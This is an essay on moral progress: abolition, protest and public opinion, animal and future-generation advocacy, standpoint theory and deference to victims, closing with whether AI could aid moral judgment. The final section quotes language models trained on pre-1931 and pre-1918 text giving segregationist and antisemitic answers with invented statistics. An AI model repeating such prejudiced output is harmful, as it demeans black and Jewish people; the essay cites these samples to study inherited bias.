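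The coincidence in the fourth step is smaller than Huemer suggests, though, because countries did not abolish slavery independently. Britain pressed many of them to do it, and European empires carried their laws into their colonies. The spread of abolition is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each country had decided on its own. There may also be a common cause other than moral truth. According to Blunden and Lane, Jeroen Hopster explains the spread of liberal values partly by their usefulness in large societies with a complex division of labor and ties to a global economy. That would account for changes on several issues at once.

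The trend has not been steady either. Slavery had largely died out in northwestern Europe by about 1500, but Europeans then shipped some twelve million Africans across the Atlantic over the next three and a half centuries. A planter in 1750 who judged by the previous two hundred years would have concluded that the trend favored slavery. Huemer can reply that the longer trend counts, but he needs to say how long a period to consider without choosing one because it favors liberalism.

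Another version of his explanation is easier to defend. Joshua Cohen argued in "The Arc of the Moral Universe" (1997) that slavery was vulnerable partly because it was unjust. It violated the basic interests of enslaved people, so they resisted, and a system that has to suppress constant resistance is weaker than one that people willingly support. The revolts in Saint-Domingue and Jamaica fit this account. Cohen's argument does not require a special faculty for perceiving moral truth, but it assumes that violating people's basic interests is unjust, which is the judgment Stephens refused to make about slaves.

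### Can we judge the process alone?

Rahel Jaeggi distrusts theories that measure societies by a fixed goal, because Europeans have often used them to call other peoples backward. She borrows the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty's image of a "waiting room of history" for societies that supposedly are not ready yet. Abolition was also used to treat people this way. Apprenticeship made freed people wait for full freedom because they were supposedly not ready for it, and later in the nineteenth century European governments justified colonising Africa partly as a way to suppress slavery.

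In *Précis*, a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, Jaeggi (2025) judges a change by how it comes about, not by where it leads. People need not foresee where a change will lead, just as the inventor of the wheel was not aiming at the racing car. Jaeggi argues that a society makes progress when it learns from its crises, above all by repairing institutions that failed to solve the problems they were meant to solve. It regresses when something blocks this learning. She thinks people can tell progress from regression without a prior idea of the good.

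Jaeggi's theory seems to fit slavery, because states that censored the mail and silenced witnesses were plainly keeping people from learning from experience. But Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, doubts that she can tell learning from its opposite without relying on moral views she already holds. Supporters of Donald Trump and of the AfD, a far-right German party, would say experience has taught them that mass immigration failed. Fuerstein thinks they are badly mistaken, but his reasons rest on his own factual and moral beliefs. Southern planters likewise said they had learned from Jamaica. Correcting their facts might not have changed their minds, since a person can know how slaves lived and still prefer a society with masters.

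Fuerstein prefers John Dewey's approach, which is also Anderson's starting point. On his reading of Dewey, a society makes progress when its members become more satisfied with the social order, in a way that survives good information, careful thought and sympathetic contact with others. He admits that this standard rests on liberal values such as equality and freedom, and that it leads to uncomfortable comparisons, such as that Sweden treats women better than Pakistan does. He calls this "weak hegemony", meaning that it favors Western societies without licensing anyone to coerce the others. He thinks any theory strong enough to condemn oppression at home will also rank societies abroad. *Trust the Process* (2025), another reply to Jaeggi, finds nothing objectionable in calling particular changes progress, and argues that she has not justified her refusal to do so.

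Fuerstein has the stronger argument in this exchange. He observes that when a tradition makes people miserable, its defender must say either that those people don't matter equally or that they don't know what they need. Proslavery writers made both claims. We can often refute the second by seeing what happens when people get what they ask for, as when freed people farmed for themselves. The first is a moral claim, and no description of how people learn can refute it without some commitment to equality.

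That commitment came from outside the slaveholders' creed, but it could come from within their societies. In 1789 nearly nine out of ten people in Saint-Domingue were slaves, so anyone who says that this society accepted slavery is describing the opinion of a small minority. However, slaves who rejected their own enslavement did not always reject slavery in general. The Maroons of Jamaica, whose communities had grown from runaways, agreed in treaties of 1739 and 1740 to return later fugitives to their owners. Haiti's constitution of 1805, by contrast, abolished slavery forever. It was issued under Dessalines, a former slave, twenty-eight years before the British Parliament voted to end slavery in the Caribbean.

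## Does the pattern hold beyond abolition?

Anderson draws a general lesson about power from the end of slavery in one country in her 2015 paper on moral bias. One objection is that a single case can't establish a law of history, especially when British abolition went so differently. Her work on free labor adds Haiti and Jamaica, and she often cites the American civil rights movement, but these are all struggles over slavery or its aftermath. The lesson also seems too strong. If the powerful change only when their victims resist in large numbers, we would expect no laws protecting animals, infants or people not yet born, yet all three have some legal protection.

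If Anderson's theory holds beyond abolition, protest should change moral opinion in other conflicts too, and groups that can't protest should do badly. She also needs a way to tell movements that correct a moral error from movements that spread one.

### Protest and public opinion

In December 1962 about 5 percent of Americans told pollsters that civil rights was the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, the year of the Birmingham demonstrations and the March on Washington, 48 percent did. Wasow (2020) argues in *Agenda Seeding* that black activists raised public concern about civil rights by staging events that newspapers and television wanted to cover.

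To see whether this affected votes, Wasow followed American counties through the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He compared those within 100 miles of a recent black-led protest with those farther away. In counties that were at least 90 percent white, a nonviolent protest nearby raised the Democratic vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests in which the protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

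Protests don't happen at random, so Wasow also used rainfall to estimate their effect. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, 137 protests turned violent, but rain kept people at home in some places. From that week's rainfall, he estimates that violent protest reduced the Democratic vote share in mostly white counties by between 5.6 and 7.9 percentage points. Rain before the assassination or later in the month showed no such relation to the vote. Using a more cautious estimate of about two points, he simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the violence, and Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about three quarters of the runs.

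These results complicate Anderson's idea of contention, which covers everything from petitions to revolts as if they all had the same effect. Newspapers wrote about rights when protesters stayed peaceful, even if the police attacked them, and about riots when protesters turned violent. But Wasow limits his theory to countries with elections and an independent press. The Jamaican rebels of 1831 could not vote, and their government could flog them for complaining, so these results don't show that they should have marched peacefully instead.

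The voters who moved were mainly white moderates in the Midwest and the Mid-Atlantic states. Like Amos Lawrence in Boston, they were bystanders to the system the protesters were attacking. In the South, where white opinion was most hostile, the nonviolent protests of the Poor People's Campaign in 1968 were associated with lower turnout and a lower Democratic vote. Wasow's evidence for the benefits of nonviolent protest is also weaker than his evidence for the harm done by violence, because he had a rainfall test only for violence. And a vote for Humphrey is only a rough sign of a voter's views on racial equality.

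Anderson's theory requires a lasting change in beliefs. Mazumder (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes*, looked for such a change in surveys of more than 150,000 people taken about forty-five years after the protests. White people in counties where civil rights protests took place in the early 1960s expressed less racial resentment than white people in other counties. They were also more likely to be Democrats and to support affirmative action, meaning preferences for disadvantaged groups in jobs and university places.

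Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020), in *Did local civil rights protest liberalize whites' racial attitudes?*, reproduced the result for affirmative action, a difference of 2 percentage points, but noted that Mazumder had left out college education. Students led many of the protests, and college graduates hold more liberal views on race, so a college town would tend to have both protests and liberal residents even if neither caused the other. Once they accounted for graduates, students and some other features of each county, the effect fell by almost half and chance could explain what was left. None of the 486 versions of the analysis they tried gave a statistically significant effect on support for affirmative action. They still found that racial resentment was lower where there had been more protests.

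Mazumder's record of protests was also patchy because it relied on a single newspaper, *The New York Times*. Biggs and colleagues found that the record missed every protest in 20 of the 64 Southern counties where black protesters held sit-ins in the spring of 1960. Such errors would tend to obscure a real effect as well as a false one, so the lasting influence of the marches on local opinion has been neither proved nor disproved.

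### Recent American movements

Studies of one famous movement can mislead, since researchers tend to choose movements that seem to have mattered. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, therefore studied 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including guns, immigration, the climate, women's rights and race. They used counts of tweets and Google searches, and a survey of about a thousand people a day for a year and a half.

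Tweets and searches about an issue jumped when a movement began and returned to normal within about ten days, but opinions hardly moved. Gethin and Pons compared counties with and without protests and could rule out an average change in policy views of more than one percentage point. Even the Women's March of January 2017, which brought out more than four million people, had no consistent effect on attitudes, so small turnout doesn't explain the failures.

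The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Nationally, the share of people giving liberal answers to questions about race rose by about 4 points. It rose only 1 or 2 points more in counties that held protests, and that difference did not hold up once Gethin and Pons controlled for other differences between the counties. Millions of people had watched a video of the killing, which may have persuaded more of them than the marches did. That would still support part of Anderson's account, her claim that people learn from seeing what force does to its victims. Gethin and Pons add in a revised version of the paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), that these protests increased legislative activity on racial issues. They suggest that protests that break rules achieve more than orderly ones, though protests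 that turn violent can provoke a backlash.

Klein Teeselink and Melios, in *Weather to protest*, are more confident about 2020. Using rain as Wasow did, they find that the protests raised the Democratic vote that November in counties that had them. Dolan (2026), in *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash*, puts the gain at 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points and reports that it did not come from higher turnout. Residents became less likely to say that black Americans should work their way up without special favors. In the first weeks, however, people near the protests became slightly less likely to call themselves Democrats.

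However, the rain may not have isolated the effect of the protests. *Do Protests Work?*, a critical review of studies that use chance events such as weather, examined an earlier version of the paper. The review ran nine checks using rain from periods without protests, which should not have predicted the vote. In six of them the rain did predict it, and rain in the fortnight from 29 April, weeks before Floyd died, predicted the vote almost as well as rain during the protests.

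The studies show that protest reliably gets attention and sometimes shifts a vote by a percentage point or two. They offer little evidence that it changes moral beliefs within a few months. Anderson could answer that her examples took decades, and that comparing neighboring counties misses whatever the whole country learned from television. Both replies are fair, but they make her claim harder to test.

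Millions of Americans demonstrated for the environment on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970. In one of the most careful studies in the review, Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy found that where it rained that day, residents were less supportive of environmental protection in surveys years later. Those places also had more birth defects in the 1980s, possibly because they did less about pollution. Rain on other days predicted neither result. If the finding is right, the demonstrations helped prevent some birth defects.

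### Those who cannot protest

Long before 1970, reformers won legal protection for animals and infants, who could not organise for themselves. In 1822 Parliament made it a crime to beat or ill-treat horses, cattle and sheep, and two years later a group that included Wilberforce and Buxton founded a society to enforce the law. In 1872, after doctors and journalists had exposed women who took in unwanted babies for money and let them die, Parliament required anyone paid to look after several infants to register.

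These laws show that reform does not require resistance by the victims. Anderson's view needs little revision to accommodate them, because other people can petition, sue and protest on a victim's behalf. This also happened in British abolition, if Tam is right that white campaigners mostly represented the enslaved.

People who speak for animals can collect some of the evidence that human victims supply by their actions. In the 1970s the zoologist Marian Dawkins let hens choose between a small battery cage and an outdoor run. The hens generally preferred the run, although those used to cages first needed some experience of it. Her experiment resembles the flight of slaves to the Union lines because in both cases observers could see what captives chose once they had a choice.

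Advocates for animals can't so easily find out when they are wrong. Black Philadelphians told Garrison that they rejected colonization, and he changed his mind. Nobody could correct the legislators who passed the 1822 act in this way. Their law punished cart drivers who beat their horses, but hunting foxes with hounds, a favorite sport of the landowners who filled Parliament, remained legal in England until 2005. Two centuries of advocacy have produced many laws against cruelty, but farming, the main use of animals, has grown enormously, and people now kill tens of billions of farmed animals a year for food. This is roughly what Anderson's theory predicts for victims who can't hold anyone accountable.

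Some animal advocates study abolition to learn how to campaign more effectively. In *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, Anthis and Anthis (2017) recommend campaigning for laws rather than asking individuals to change their diets, and making a few rescued animals famous. They doubt that dramatic protests help before the public broadly supports the goal. They also warn that crude comparisons between slavery and farming can degrade black people, because slavery's defenders likened Africans to animals to justify owning them. They instead compare two movements that oppose treating sentient beings as property. This comparison is limited because a rescued pig may win sympathy, as Equiano did, but can't argue that the campaigners' demands are too small, as Cugoano did to the British public.

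Future people can't even show a preference. Kitcher would include their perspectives in conversations about the climate, according to Justice Everywhere, and he wants moral education to develop the imagination this takes. Yoshio Kamijo and other Japanese researchers tried something similar in the laboratory. They had groups of three divide money in a way that could leave less for later groups. In their 2017 paper, *Negotiating with the future*, they report that 28 percent of ordinary groups chose the option that preserved the money for their successors, compared with 60 percent of groups in which one member had the task of speaking for those successors.

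This is encouraging, although the sums were small and the speaker lost little by being generous. Governments have dropped the role easily. Israel's parliament created the post of commissioner for future generations in 2001, with the right to comment on bills, and never appointed a successor after the commissioner's term ended in 2006. The people he represented could not object, so on Lane's view that a duty to reform begins with a complaint, it isn't clear that anyone owed them a replacement.

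### An argument about meat

Eating meat is also a direct test of moral argument, because people have power over the animals they eat and never have to answer to them. If Anderson's distrust of argument applies to everyone in that position, a good argument against eating meat should have very little effect.

Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity (*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, 2020). Each student read an article, could watch a video, and spent fifty minutes in a group discussion. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group.

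Students' questionnaire answers may not match what they eat, so the researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52 percent of purchases of $4.99 or more contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the share fell to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group.

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021) describes a second, modified version of their study. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51 to 42 percent among students who had taken the class, and did not change among other students. Half of the students in the classes also watched factory-farm footage, which made no detectable difference to their opinions but may have slightly increased the effect on what they bought. This version is weaker evidence than the first because the receipts came from only 113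 students in the classes and the comparison group was not random. In a separate experiment, *Eating to Save the Planet* (2020), Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante gave students a lecture about meat's effects on the climate and on health. The chance that a student's meal contained meat fell by nearly 5 percentage points, and in a later paper they still found an effect after three years. Because the lecture appealed partly to the students' own interests, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of moral argument.

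The Riverside results count against the broad claim that argument cannot move people who hold unaccountable power, but they don't show that it could have moved a planter. A student who skips a hamburger gives up a small pleasure, as English families did when they stopped buying slave-grown sugar, while a planter who freed his slaves gave up his fortune. Cattle ranchers would be a closer parallel to planters, but nobody has published a similar study of them. The students also had to consider the argument for a class, and they discussed it with classmates whose good opinion they may have wanted. Even so, most students did not change what they ate, and Schwitzgebel and his colleagues say they don't know which part of the teaching affected those who did.

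### When contention serves domination

After the Civil War, black men voted and held office across the South, and Mississippi sent two black senators to Washington. Many white Southerners set out to end this, and they used every method on Anderson's list except the flight of the enslaved. In 1874 a Taxpayers' Convention in South Carolina complained to Congress in a petition that the state's government was corrupt and extravagant. In Louisiana an armed organisation called the White League held rallies and published its case in friendly newspapers. That September several thousand of its men defeated the police and militia in New Orleans and held the city for three days, until federal troops arrived.

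The violence was often much worse. At Colfax, Louisiana, in April 1873, white attackers killed at least sixty black men, many of them after they had surrendered. In Mississippi in 1875, armed Democrats broke up Republican meetings and murdered local leaders. That autumn the Republicans received seven votes in Yazoo County, where most people were black. When the governor asked for troops, the U.S. attorney general replied that the public was "tired out" with these yearly outbreaks.

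The campaign succeeded by disrupting ordinary life until the state governments could not enforce their own laws, and by making Northerners reconsider whether Reconstruction was worth the trouble. It even changed moral beliefs, and for about half a century afterwards most white historians taught that giving black men the vote had been a mistake. W. E. B. Du Bois attacked that view at length in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), but it remained the standard account for another generation.

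Movements on the right can also succeed without revolts or massacres. Wasow suspects that his model suits egalitarian movements better than those that defend a hierarchy, but the evidence from studies that use weather to estimate the effects of protests is mixed. *Do Protests Work?* examines a study of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Rain on the day of its April 2009 rallies cut the Republican vote share in a later election by about one percentage point, which suggests that the rallies helped the party.

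Protest can also embolden people who already agree with it, even when its cause is harmful. Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís (2026), in *Right-Wing Protest and Hate Crimes*, studied protests in about 10,000 German municipalities between 2015 and 2019. When the weather was pleasant, right-wing protests drew bigger crowds and more coverage, and the probability of hate crimes rose by 8.6 percentage points. Most of the offenders were known extremists acting alone, so the protests seem to have encouraged them rather than converted anyone. RFBerlin's *When Far-Right Protests Get More Attention, Hate Crimes Rise* adds that newspaper coverage of counter-protests reduced such crimes elsewhere.

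Anderson's conditions exclude the White League, but only as a source of moral knowledge. The League was not challenging unaccountable power, because the Republican governments of the South had to answer to white voters. Congress had restored the right to hold office to nearly all former Confederates in 1872, and white voters in Virginia and Tennessee had already elected conservative governments. The League objected that black people could vote and hold office too.

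The campaign of the 1870s also suppressed the testimony that Anderson wants contention to bring out, by killing witnesses and frightening voters into silence. One test of a struggle is therefore whether more of the people affected could speak, vote and testify after it than before. Emancipation passes this test, but Mississippi in 1875 does not. An observer can apply the test without first deciding which side was right about Reconstruction, but must assume that a black farmer's testimony is worth hearing, which the White League denied.

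Black survivors of the Colfax massacre described the killings to a federal jury in New Orleans, and in 1874 the jury convicted three of the attackers of conspiracy. The Supreme Court threw out the convictions two years later.

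## Who judges injustice better, its victims or someone with no stake?

The Colfax trial depended on survivors, who knew what the attackers had done to them, and on jurors, who were supposed to have nothing to gain from either verdict. Courts separate these roles because people tend to judge their own disputes badly. But a juror who has never feared for his life may also misjudge a witness who has. Some philosophers model good moral judgment on the detached juror, and others start from what the witness knows.

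### The impartial spectator and the ideal observer

Adam Smith gave the classic account of detachment in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He thought we judge other people by imagining ourselves in their situation and asking whether we would feel as they do. In *The Sympathetic Imagination*, Churcher (2016) uses this idea to ask how people might come to recognise those their society devalues.

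We judge ourselves less well because our own concerns seem so large. In Smith's example, a man who expects to lose his little finger tomorrow can't sleep tonight, but sleeps soundly after hearing that an earthquake has swallowed China. To correct this bias, he has to look at himself as an impartial spectator would, meaning an imagined onlooker who understands the situation and favors nobody.

Smith knew that this correction often fails. He warned that our moral feelings are most easily corrupted when indulgent, partial spectators are nearby and the impartial one is far away, as when a planter socialized only with other planters. In his lectures on law at Glasgow in the 1760s, he predicted that republics would hardly ever abolish slavery because their lawmakers owned slaves. British history partly supports his prediction. The Jamaican Assembly, which slaveholders controlled, resisted emancipation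 until the British Parliament, most of whose members owned no slaves, imposed it.

Roderick Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, used the spectator to define rightness. To call an act right, on his theory, is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every nonmoral fact, can vividly imagine all of them at once, has no stake in the outcome, feels no passion for or against particular people, judges consistently and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth excluded moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew what was right. Kawall points out that such theories are strong because they hold that the observer's approval *makes* an act right, not just that the observer is good at recognising right acts. People can also use the ideal more modestly, as a description of good judgment.

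Firth's observer has accurately imagined what it is like to be flogged and to see one's children sold, so this ideal of detachment includes knowledge of the victim's experience. No human being meets this description, and whether an AI could come closer is a newer question. Having no stake in a dispute doesn't give real judges, such as legislators in London, any knowledge of it, and can leave them with little reason to learn more.

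### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theory holds that subordinate groups can learn things about a social order that dominant groups miss. It began with Karl Marx's idea that workers could see how capitalism operates from a position their employers did not share. Feminist scholars such as Dorothy Smith, Nancy Hartsock and Patricia Hill Collins developed it in the 1970s and 1980s. Collins wrote about black women who worked as maids in white homes and saw how the families lived without ever belonging to them. Their employers rarely saw how the maids lived.

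Frederick Douglass described how slavery produced the same imbalance. Colonel Edward Lloyd of Maryland owned so many slaves that he did not recognise them all. He once met one of them on the road and asked whether his master treated him well. The man did not know who he was talking to and said no. A few weeks later, the overseer sold him to a Georgia trader for finding fault with his master. Douglass says such cases led slaves nearly always to tell anyone who asked that they were contented. The slaves knew this answer was a precaution, but a visitor might well have believed it.

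In the same chapter, Douglass describes slaves who came to blows over whose master was richer or kinder, as if a master's greatness passed to his slaves. Experience of slavery did not protect them from the values of slaveholding society, and standpoint theorists allow for this. According to Milanovich's *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* (2025), the original versions of the theory called for interpreting marginalised people's beliefs in light of the ideology that had distorted them, rather than accepting whatever they believed. In this sense, people achieve a standpoint by working through their experience, usually together. Love of All Wisdom's skeptical essay *Being marginalized doesn't make you smarter* (2026) notes that Collins herself rejected the view that the marginalised are always right.

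Arguments about whether victims judge best often run together three claims:

1. Victims know facts about their treatment that other people lack.
2. Victims understand better than other people why the treatment is wrong.
3. Outsiders should therefore defer to victims.

Someone can accept the claim about facts and reject the other two, just as a doctor can believe a patient about where it hurts without having to accept the patient's diagnosis.

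### Do victims know facts that others can't?

The philosopher Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression, but he thinks this is because they have more opportunity and motive to learn about it, and that outsiders could learn most of the same things if they made the effort. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello 2025) describes Dror's main example, Jane, a white expert on the civil rights movement who knows every fact, including the moral facts, about the oppression of black people in the United States. She does not know how it feels to be a black woman who experiences racism, but Dror thinks she can still understand how American racism works as well as anyone.

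Dror makes an exception for claims that depend on how someone feels. The person a remark was aimed at usually knows best whether it hurt. But most claims about oppression concern how people are treated, such as whether they can vote or leave their jobs, and outsiders can check those. He concludes that privileged people are often to blame for their ignorance, since nothing about their position prevents them from learning.

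A marriage on a Georgia plantation illustrates his point. Fanny Kemble, an English actress, had married Pierce Butler, who inherited rice and cotton estates with hundreds of slaves. She spent the winter of 1838–39 there and kept a journal. Enslaved women asked her for a month's rest after childbirth instead of three weeks, and she wrote down how many children each had lost. She learned this even though the estates supported her own household. Her husband had at least as much opportunity to learn it, but he eventually refused to hear any more petitions that came through her.

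Kemble's journal also shows how an outsider learns what victims know, which Dror's example leaves out. Jane knows everything because the story says so, but Kemble learned what she did because the women told her and she believed them. An outsider can share the victims' knowledge, but usually has to get much of it from victims who can speak safely, and those on Colonel Lloyd's estate could not.

### Do victims understand the wrong better?

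Vanello thinks Dror has overlooked something that only victims can understand directly. A person who has suffered a serious wrong has to go on living as someone it happened to. Fitting the event into their life story hurts, and this pain is part of what makes the act wrong. On Vanello's view, this is why a historian's knowledge of the Holocaust can't simply replace a survivor's testimony. Vanello doesn't conclude that survivors know better about everything; the historian may explain much better how the Holocaust came about.

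The argument is convincing about one part of a wrong, but people who live through an injustice can't always explain it. Vanello discusses Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University who left her job in the 1970s because a senior scientist kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could not describe what had happened and said her reasons were personal, so the state turned her down. In 1975 women who had taken up her case realised that they had all had similar experiences, and they settled on the name "sexual harassment". Wood already knew the facts, but she and the others came to understand the wrong by comparing their experiences, and could then explain it to people who had never suffered it.

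Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's stricter test of moral understanding, which requires people to explain in their own words why something is wrong and apply that reason to similar cases. Olaudah Equiano would have failed this test in 1776. Ten years after buying his freedom, he helped choose enslaved Africans in Jamaica for a plantation on the Central American coast and then supervised their work. His own enslavement had taught him a great deal, but he seems to have come to object to slavery in general later, and partly by other means.

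Black abolitionists often understood slavery better than their white allies, as when they demanded equal rights from people who offered pity. Their experience probably helped, and so did decades of conventions, newspapers and arguments with one another, which fits the idea that a standpoint is something people have to achieve.

### Should outsiders defer?

Laurence Thomas, who taught philosophy at Syracuse University, made the best-known case for deferring to victims in *Moral Deference* (1993). His argument concerns people in what he calls diminished social categories, groups that a society unjustly values less than others. It runs roughly like this:

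1. Belonging to such a group shapes a person's feelings and memories over a lifetime.
2. People outside the group can't reproduce those feelings and memories by imagining themselves in that person's place.
3. So if her account doesn't match what they imagine, the mismatch is not evidence that she is wrong.
4. They therefore owe her a presumption in favor of her own account of her experience.

If a black woman in a mostly white society says that she has experienced racism, for instance, her listeners should take the claim especially seriously, even if they can't imagine it. Thomas challenges Smith's confidence that a spectator can imagine himself in another person's situation. Pearlman and Williams, in *Why You Ought to Defer*, quote his remark that "no amount of imagination in the world" can give someone another person's experiences and memories. The warning applies to Ross's readers, who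 imagined a slave's life and found it secure.

A presumption is weaker than a duty to agree, because other evidence can outweigh it. It covers a person's account of her experience, but not every conclusion she draws from it. Pearlman and Williams also allow for contrary evidence, arguing that outsiders ought to defer when the speaker is better informed and deserves their trust, and when they have no good reason to doubt her. They also distinguish believing what someone says from acting on it. A member of Parliament in 1788 who was unsure whether Cugoano was right about slavery could still have voted to stop the slave ships while he looked into it. Each month of waiting would have sent thousands more people into slavery if Cugoano was right, whereas stopping the ships would have lost merchants some trade if he was wrong.

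Chamberlain's main example is much smaller. In 2022, a prisoner in an English jail told Chamberlain, who was teaching a philosophy course there, that not being offered a boiled egg in years was a real injustice. Chamberlain believed him. The prisoner knew better than his teacher what it is like to go without ordinary food for that long, but whether it was unjust could also depend on things he might not know, such as the kitchen's budget. Chamberlain recommends that philosophers start by trusting such testimony and then examine it with the people who gave it, which is more sensible than dismissing them or agreeing with everything they say.

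Deference is harder still when victims disagree. In *What does identitarian deference require?*, Bruenig (2013) objects that anyone who wants to defer to an oppressed group has to decide which of its members to follow, and can't settle that by deferring. In August 1843, black delegates met in Buffalo, New York, to discuss how to end slavery. Henry Highland Garnet, who had escaped slavery in Maryland as a child, wanted the convention to endorse an address urging slaves to resist their masters, by force if necessary. Douglass, who had also escaped slavery in Maryland, spoke against it, and the convention rejected it by a single vote. A white abolitionist who had decided to defer to former slaves would still have had to judge which of the two had the better argument.

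Nobody who was still enslaved could attend the convention, and the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò worries about this kind of absence. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he recalls a white journalist who offered to hand over a story to him because she did not know what it was like to be black. But he was a professor, the son of skilled immigrants from Nigeria, and he had not lived through what she wanted to write about either. The advantages that separated his life from her subjects' lives had also put him in a position to receive her offer. Táíwò calls the usual result elite capture, in which a group's best-placed members gain control of its agenda and resources. He also doubts that suffering teaches people much, writing that "oppression is not a prep school."

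Táíwò would rather people build institutions that gather information from those who are usually absent. His example is Flint, Michigan, where residents noticed discolored, foul-smelling tap water a month after the city changed its supply in 2014. State officials insisted the water was safe and left two contaminated samples out of a report. The residents knew something was wrong but needed laboratories to measure the lead, so scientists who merely deferred to them would have been little help. They found scientists who could test the water, distributed sampling kits to their neighbors and proved the officials wrong.

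### Gradual or immediate emancipation?

In 1833 British ministers wanted a long apprenticeship for colonial slaves, while many abolitionists wanted immediate full freedom. To choose well, Firth's ideal observer would need to know how freed people would behave, how owners would use the power they kept, what another year of forced labor would be like, and how much Parliament would accept.

Enslaved people could have answered the questions about owners and forced labor better than anyone in London. They also had evidence about how they would behave once free. Many Jamaican slaves already grew most of their own food on small plots and sold the surplus at Sunday markets, and nobody had to whip them to do it. But the parliamentary committees that took evidence on slavery in 1832 heard mainly from planters, officials and missionaries.

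A detached judge who relied on such witnesses could easily go wrong. He might treat freedom and property as two interests of the same kind and look for a point halfway between them, which is roughly what apprenticeship was. Like Condorcet with his timetable, he would not be harmed by the delay. Even a judge who supported immediate emancipation could misunderstand what enslaved people wanted freedom for. Lord Howick, a junior minister at the Colonial Office, favored immediate emancipation and resigned when the government chose apprenticeship. But he had also planned a land tax to push freed people back to work on the plantations, when many of them wanted to farm for themselves.

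Someone who deferred to the people involved would have made different mistakes. Many of the Jamaicans who rebelled in 1831 knew their owners well but wrongly believed that the king had already freed them and that their owners were hiding it. Deferring to the members of the oppressed group who were easiest to reach would have been risky too. Jamaica's free people of color had suffered legal discrimination until 1830, and some could publish newspapers and petition the government, but many owned slaves.

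The planters also claimed to know best from experience, and often complained that their critics had never seen a sugar estate. Experience alone therefore can't settle whom to believe. A judge also has to ask what each side had reason to notice and what would happen to people who spoke honestly, since a slave who criticised slavery might be flogged or sold, while a planter who praised it risked nothing.

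Antigua's legislature skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone on 1 August 1834. No disorder followed, and the estates kept working. This is strong evidence against the idea that slaves needed years of preparation before they could live peacefully as free people. It doesn't prove that immediate freedom would have gone as smoothly in Jamaica, because Antigua, like Barbados, had little spare land.

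Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* proposes seeking evidence from the oppressed first without fully deferring to them. That policy would have suited Parliament in 1833. Legislators would have had to protect enslaved witnesses from punishment, compare their testimony with other evidence and still decide for themselves what to pass.

### What the case for contention requires

Anderson's case for contention requires only that victims know facts that other people do not. In a line that Vanello quotes, she bases the advantage of the oppressed on their "privileged access to certain experiences" and the information these provide. Her case holds even if outsiders could in principle learn this information. If Dror is right that they could but usually have too little motive, contention is useful because it can supply the motive. Pierce Butler, for example, would have found it harder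 to ignore hundreds of people refusing to harvest his rice than to ignore his wife's petitions.

Anderson's theory is stronger if victims also often understand the wrong better, since they can then correct a movement's demands as well as its facts. But the theory would still hold if they reached that understanding through debate and shared it with their allies. It does not require anyone to defer to victims. Contention forces powerful people to answer a claim, and they may still have good reasons to reject it. William Lloyd Garrison gave up colonization after listening to its black opponents, but in the 1850s he and Douglass quarreled bitterly over whether the United States Constitution supported slavery. Garrison thought it did, and he was not obliged to change his mind because Douglass had been a slave.

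## What could an AI contribute to moral change?

If Garrison and Douglass had asked an AI to settle their quarrel over the Constitution, it would have been a detached reasoner, with no side in the conflict and no stake in the result. It might also have reasoned better than either of them. By December 2026, AI had proved famous mathematical conjectures, and computers had checked some of the proofs step by step.

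A computer can check a proof because mathematicians agree on the axioms it starts from. Slavery's defenders seldom failed at deducing conclusions from their premises. Dabney's answer to the Golden Rule follows from his premises, but its flaw is the premise that black people were unfit for freedom. A stronger reasoner could have told him that he had not supported that premise, but he already knew, and said, that the dispute depended on whether slaves were entitled to freedom. An AI's potential contribution therefore depends less on its skill at inference than on the information it has and the job people give it.

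### A judge made from old books

An AI does not profit from slavery as the owner of a sugar estate did, so it lacks the motive that Anderson thinks corrupts people with unaccountable power. But language models learn by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text, and people with power wrote much of the text that survives. Researchers have begun to train models only on old writing. These models show what a reasoner can absorb from a society without sharing any of its interests.

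*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest language models trained on historical text, in this case 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English published before 1931. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) quotes the model's reply to a user who asked whether it would let a black professor teach its child. The reply was that it would not, because "Black and white should be kept separate."

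Two Polish models trained on writing from before 1918 did something similar. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), researchers prompted them with the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a province of Austria-Hungary. The smaller model produced a stock villain of the period, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated demographic writing with invented statistics, giving the province 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, only 82,000 Jews in total. The prompt named the topic, so these samples show that the models can produce such writing but not how often they would.

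None of these models stood to gain from what it wrote, so a prejudice that began as an excuse for somebody's advantage can evidently survive in a reasoner that doesn't benefit from it.

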